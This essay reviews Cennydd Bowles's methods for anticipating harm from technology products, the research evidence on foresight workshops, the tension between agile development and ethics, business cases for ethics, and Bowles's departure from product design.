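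In his 2021 talk, Bowles warned against technocracy, in which experts make the ethical decisions for everyone else. The slogan on his slides is "Design with, not just for". He repeated this message at a workshop held by Britain's data protection and competition regulators. In *Thoughts on harmful design*, he calls for activists, lawmakers, regulators and academics to work on the problem, and for dialogue with the public, particularly the vulnerable people most at risk.

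His classroom exercise fits this view rather badly. An ethics committee of Meta employees, deciding in private whether Facebook may announce people's feelings, is very close to the technocracy he warns about. The exercise seems excellent for teaching students to argue, and Bowles had only a semester. A real committee would need some of the people it was discussing to be present, and would need to settle beforehand what happens if they say no.

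## Does this kind of anticipation work, and will companies do it?

Nobody appears to have published a study of what happens to products or their users after one of Bowles's workshops. The best evidence comes from researchers who have tried similar methods with other teams.

Such a method could succeed by getting people to list more harms, by getting them to change the product, or by preventing injuries. Bowles ultimately wants fewer people to get hurt, but almost all the evidence is about whether people list more harms, and a team can list many harms and still ship the product it had planned.

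### Longer lists of harms

In *Reinventing the Wheel*, Epp, Moesgen and colleagues (2022) describe Future Ripples, a half-day workshop they designed because a full foresight process can take months. Participants look for early signs of change and choose a what-if scenario. They then map its immediate consequences, and the consequences of those, in widening rings. The rings come from an older technique, the Futures Wheel, which the futurist Jerome Glenn warned could turn into "messy intellectual spaghetti" without a skilled facilitator.

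Epp and colleagues ran four workshops, revising their method after each one, and concluded that it can strengthen a team's ability to anticipate and help it produce varied, plausible futures. They based this on their own notes, an online form for outside participants and an interview with one group leader. That's a sensible way to improve a workshop, but they were judging their own method, and futures that seem plausible to participants may never happen.

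Darby, Sawyer and Bencomo (2023), in *Approaching Unanticipated Consequences*, tested a diagram called the Consequences and Futures Model, which prompts people to consider outside shocks, as well as effects on users, non-users and other organisations. In 2022 they held three two-hour workshops, two with staff from a large telecoms company and one with computer science academics and postgraduates. The telecoms staff came away with a specific idea of what a technology might do in their workplace, while the academics reached a broader understanding of a whole class of technologies. Their later *Speculation for RE* says the workshops broadened people's view of social effects. It also describes the model as "not predictive" and leaves fitting it into real software development to future work.

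The three cases that inspired the model are more revealing than the workshops. One is the AirTag, a tracker Apple released in 2021 for finding lost belongings. Stalkers soon used it to follow people. iPhones automatically warned their owners when a stranger's AirTag was nearby, but Android users had to install an app and run the scans themselves, even though researchers at TU Darmstadt had shown that automatic warnings were possible. A team that spent an afternoon writing a persona non grata would very probably have identified stalkers as a risk, and a list of non-users would have included people with Android phones.

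Both armies in Ukraine also used commercial drones made by DJI for reconnaissance. When Ukraine asked DJI to block Russia's use of them, the company replied that technical limits kept it from changing the product. It stopped selling in both countries, but the drones already there kept flying. This is a decent argument for thinking about misuse before the design is fixed.

The last case is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu built for the UK Post Office. Its bugs created false shortfalls, and the Post Office prosecuted the people who ran its branches over them. Some went to prison and some took their own lives. Darby and colleagues blame the Post Office's conduct more than the bugs, since every large system has bugs. The contracts gave both organisations reasons not to believe the branches' reports. A workshop might well have predicted accounting errors, but the Post Office was already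 ignoring reports of them from its own branches.

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* adds a comparison group by having only some participants read stories about people using healthcare AI before considering its possible harms. Those who read no stories put 79.1% of their answers under privacy and wellbeing, while the readers spread theirs more evenly over all 17 types of harm. This supports Bowles's belief that people need something concrete to prompt their imagination. But a more even spread isn't necessarily more accurate. If the main danger of a mental health chatbot is to its users' wellbeing, a team could do worse by dividing its attention among 17 categories.

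*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) reports that AI help sometimes made people better at identifying harms and proposing remedies, and made them less anxious about the task. They wanted the AI to help them think but not to make the judgements. Proposing a remedy goes further towards changing the product than identifying a harm does, but someone still has to implement the remedy.

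Other tools start from harms that have already happened. *RiskLens* (2026) describes two such tools. BLIP collects accounts of technology's bad effects from online articles, and Farsight shows developers incident reports related to what they are building. Using real cases partly answers the worry that teams will waste time on imaginary dangers, but records of past harms can't include a kind of harm that hasn't happened yet.

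*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a paper on practitioners who see no need for responsible AI work, finds that companies have an "abundance" of templates and frameworks available. Rigotti's thesis on user-experience designers found that they saw some need to anticipate problems but used no method for doing so at the start of a project. They relied on usability testing, which can reveal that a customer can't find a button but misses harm to people who never use the product, such as the customer's neighbours.

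Shruthi Chivukula and Colin Gray included a couple of Bowles's ideas among the 100 entries in their book *Universal Methods of Ethical Design*. This shows that other specialists find the ideas worth passing on, but not that the ideas prevent harm. Bowles recommends the book warmly but adds that tools aren't enough, and that teams also need "occasionally brave conversations" about which values to put first.

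To test this convincingly, researchers would have to train some product teams, leave similar teams untrained, and compare the harm their products did over several years. The test would be expensive, and few companies would want the results published.

### Building first and looking later

Bowles partly blames the way software companies work. Many use agile development, building in short cycles and revising the product as feedback comes in. Start-ups often follow the Lean Startup method: they release a basic product early, measure how customers respond, and adjust it.

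Bowles wrote *Empiricism as anti-ethics* in response to a public conversation about harassment between Twitter's Jack Dorsey and the journalist Kara Swisher. He objected to the motto "Observe, learn, and improve" because a company that learns only by observing has to wait until somebody gets hurt. He thinks that, because of agile and lean, the industry believes unintended consequences are unforeseeable and is tempted to put "validation over values". In *New talk*, his summary of a lecture at the University of Washington in spring 2024, he still called agile and lean "thorns in the side of practical tech ethics work".

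He has since extended the complaint to A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users and compares the numbers. In *Figure and ground* (2025), published in his newsletter NowNext, he argues that a team that looks only at numbers can miss other evidence that it is harming someone.

Darby and colleagues agree that agile work narrows people's attention, leaving developers "able to look little further forward than the date of the next release". Budd (2021), another designer, says individual designers end up trying to sneak futures exercises into projects, and colleagues may see these exercises as a distraction from targets.

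Others think agile is part of the solution. In January 2019, the British think tank Doteveryone launched consequence scanning, a dedicated event for agile teams (*An Agile approach to designing for the consequences of technology*, 2019). Brown explains in *Agile Approach to Designing for Consequences* (2019) that the event fits into the normal development cycle, so a team can consider consequences "early and often". Zuber, Gogoll and colleagues go further in *Empowered and embedded*, arguing that agile processes are especially well suited to ethical deliberation.

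They have a good point. If the duty to look for harms grows with the product, a team needs to look repeatedly, and a two-week cycle gives it about 26 chances a year. Each session may cover only the next feature, leaving nobody to consider the features' combined effects, but a company that wanted to consider them could schedule time for it. The "misaligned incentives" that Budd identifies seem closer to the root of the problem than the length of the cycle.

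Bowles's attack on empiricism is also somewhat awkward. He is right that a company shouldn't need an experiment on real people to discover that stalking is bad, but he would need empirical evidence, not just reasoning about values, to show whether his methods reduce it.

### Knowing better

A company with plenty of time can also foresee a harm and go ahead anyway. In his 2021 slides, Bowles calls this "akrasia", which he explains as "consciously unethical behaviour". Philosophers use the Greek word to mean acting against one's better judgement, as when a smoker who wants to quit lights another cigarette.

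It isn't obvious that a company can be akratic. Silver (2024), in *Corporate Weakness of Will*, notes that philosophers have discussed this kind of failure much less in companies than in people. A company is akratic only if it has concluded, all things considered, that it shouldn't do what it is doing. If its executives publish ethical principles but care more about growth, they aren't weak-willed when they choose growth, because they are doing what they think best.

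A rule that nothing launches without a review of possible harms might help a weak-willed company, much as giving the cigarettes to a friend might help the smoker. But a company that simply prefers growth will ignore or abolish the rule.

Bowles's later writing suggests he thinks preference is the bigger problem. He told a workshop held by British regulators that harmful design is common because it produces "the exact outcomes the system rewards". He defended designers as mostly empathetic and blamed product managers who chase metrics, unchecked growth teams, and the belief that harm to outsiders is somebody else's problem. Both diagnoses can be true of one company, as when a designer ships a feature against their own judgement for a boss who doesn't share their qualms.

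### When harm pays

One way to change the boss's mind is to argue that ethics is good for business, as Bowles has done. In his 2021 slides, he cites a Salesforce survey in which 86% of respondents said they were more loyal to companies with good ethics. He also cites CNBC figures showing that the share of software engineers who accepted Facebook's job offers fell from about 90% in 2016 to about 50% in 2019.

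In early 2025 Bowles was helping a client make a similar case, based on lower risk, new revenue and cost savings. He wrote on his blog that the caveats were the most important part of the document he had sent. If a company behaves well only because it is profitable, it has no grounds to object when someone proposes something horrifying but more profitable. So he also appeals to the organisation's mission, to employees' sense of duty, and to their wish to be the same person at work as at home. He finds that middle and senior managers often dismiss these reasons as naive, but that top leaders do so less. He also finds that senior staff who don't manage anyone are often more convinced by them than by the financial case.

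The Facebook figures illustrate his warning. Engineers could turn the company down because they had other offers. When jobs are scarce, a company can behave badly and still hire the people it wants. Bowles later told the regulators' workshop that the technology industry's crash had eroded the worker power behind the ethics movement.

Moral reasons don't expire like this, but an engineer who finds them convincing still can't overrule a growth target, while a regulator sometimes can. This is a good reason to accept Bowles's view, in the Washington talk, that choosing between regulation and practitioners' ethics is a false dichotomy. People building a product can spot a harm before lawmakers hear of it, and regulators can force the company to act on it. A large enough fine also restores the business case for preventing the harm by making it unprofitable.

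Companies can still exploit the supposed choice by pointing to their ethics training as proof that they don't need regulating. Bowles asks in his slides whether technology ethics is "just regulation avoidance".

### Inside or outside the team

Aza Raskin's red teams would work apart from a company's usual product and leadership processes. Bowles considers placing such a group either outside or inside the product team and says "both make some sense". Outsiders have less to lose by delivering bad news, while insiders want the product to ship but know how it is about to change and can alter it the same week.

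Insiders need few resources to run a premortem, which Darby and colleagues mention alongside red teams. Everyone assumes the project has already failed and suggests reasons why, so people with doubts can speak without seeming disloyal.

In AI companies, red teaming usually means attacking a model to see whether it will produce something dangerous. Bowles's Washington talk covered what was then emerging about this practice and how it could improve. Red teaming is narrower than the foresight he teaches. Testers need a working model, so they start after the company has made many of its decisions. They mostly learn what an attacker could make the model do, and are less likely to learn how it will affect people's jobs or friendships when millions use it as intended.

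Outsiders now do some of this work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026 that six staff of the nonprofit METR had employee-like access. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four outside assessors.

### Out of fashion?

In early 2025, when the British and American governments were hailing AI as a source of growth and security, Bowles predicted in *On AI maximalism* that anticipating harms would "fall from fashion". He expected bad companies to use this enthusiasm as an excuse to drop ethics, while good companies carried on with responsible AI work. Because the harms would still happen, he thought the bad companies would need people like him to clean up afterwards.

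Some later evidence supports him. In *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, February 2026), a member of Canada's AI strategy task force wrote that only four of the task force's thirty members were focused on safety and that everyone else was there to talk about growth. In *Radius collapse* (NowNext, September 2026), Bowles wrote that the flourishing responsible technology scene of a few years earlier seemed "terribly distant" and that times "remain rough for cautionary voices".

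On the other hand, researchers have kept building and testing tools for anticipating harm, and two leading AI companies have given outside evaluators more access. Bowles's prediction seems about right for the broad social foresight he sells, but wrong for technical testing of AI models. It is hard to be more exact because he never said how to measure what is in fashion, and one consultant's bookings are a small sample.

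Bowles's client list suggests who the "good companies" were. The clients he names in 2025 and 2026 include the RSPCA, Mozilla (the maker of the Firefox browser, which a nonprofit foundation owns) and GDS, the British government's digital service. None of these three answers to ordinary shareholders. Bowles wrote that he was "burned out chasing work", so if bad companies were paying for a clean-up, he seems to have received little of that money.

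By then Bowles had already announced that he was leaving the technology industry. In *Exit Interview #2*, a talk on 6 November 2025, he said he was leaving after two decades in product design because of disillusionment, not burnout (Bowles, 2025). He thought design had once tried to improve people's lives but now too often served metrics and efficiency, and that the industry was eagerly adopting methods that turned design into a commodity. Announcing the talk on his blog, he added that the "wretched desperation" of LinkedIn had been central to his decision.

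In September 2026, Bowles was about to start a full-time philosophy PhD at the University of Leeds on whether deception and manipulation are morally permissible when an AI does the designing. He had abandoned the book he was writing after admitting to himself that he had lost interest in it. He wrote that he owed nothing to the industry he had left, but he hoped his research might still help bring design back to its original purpose.
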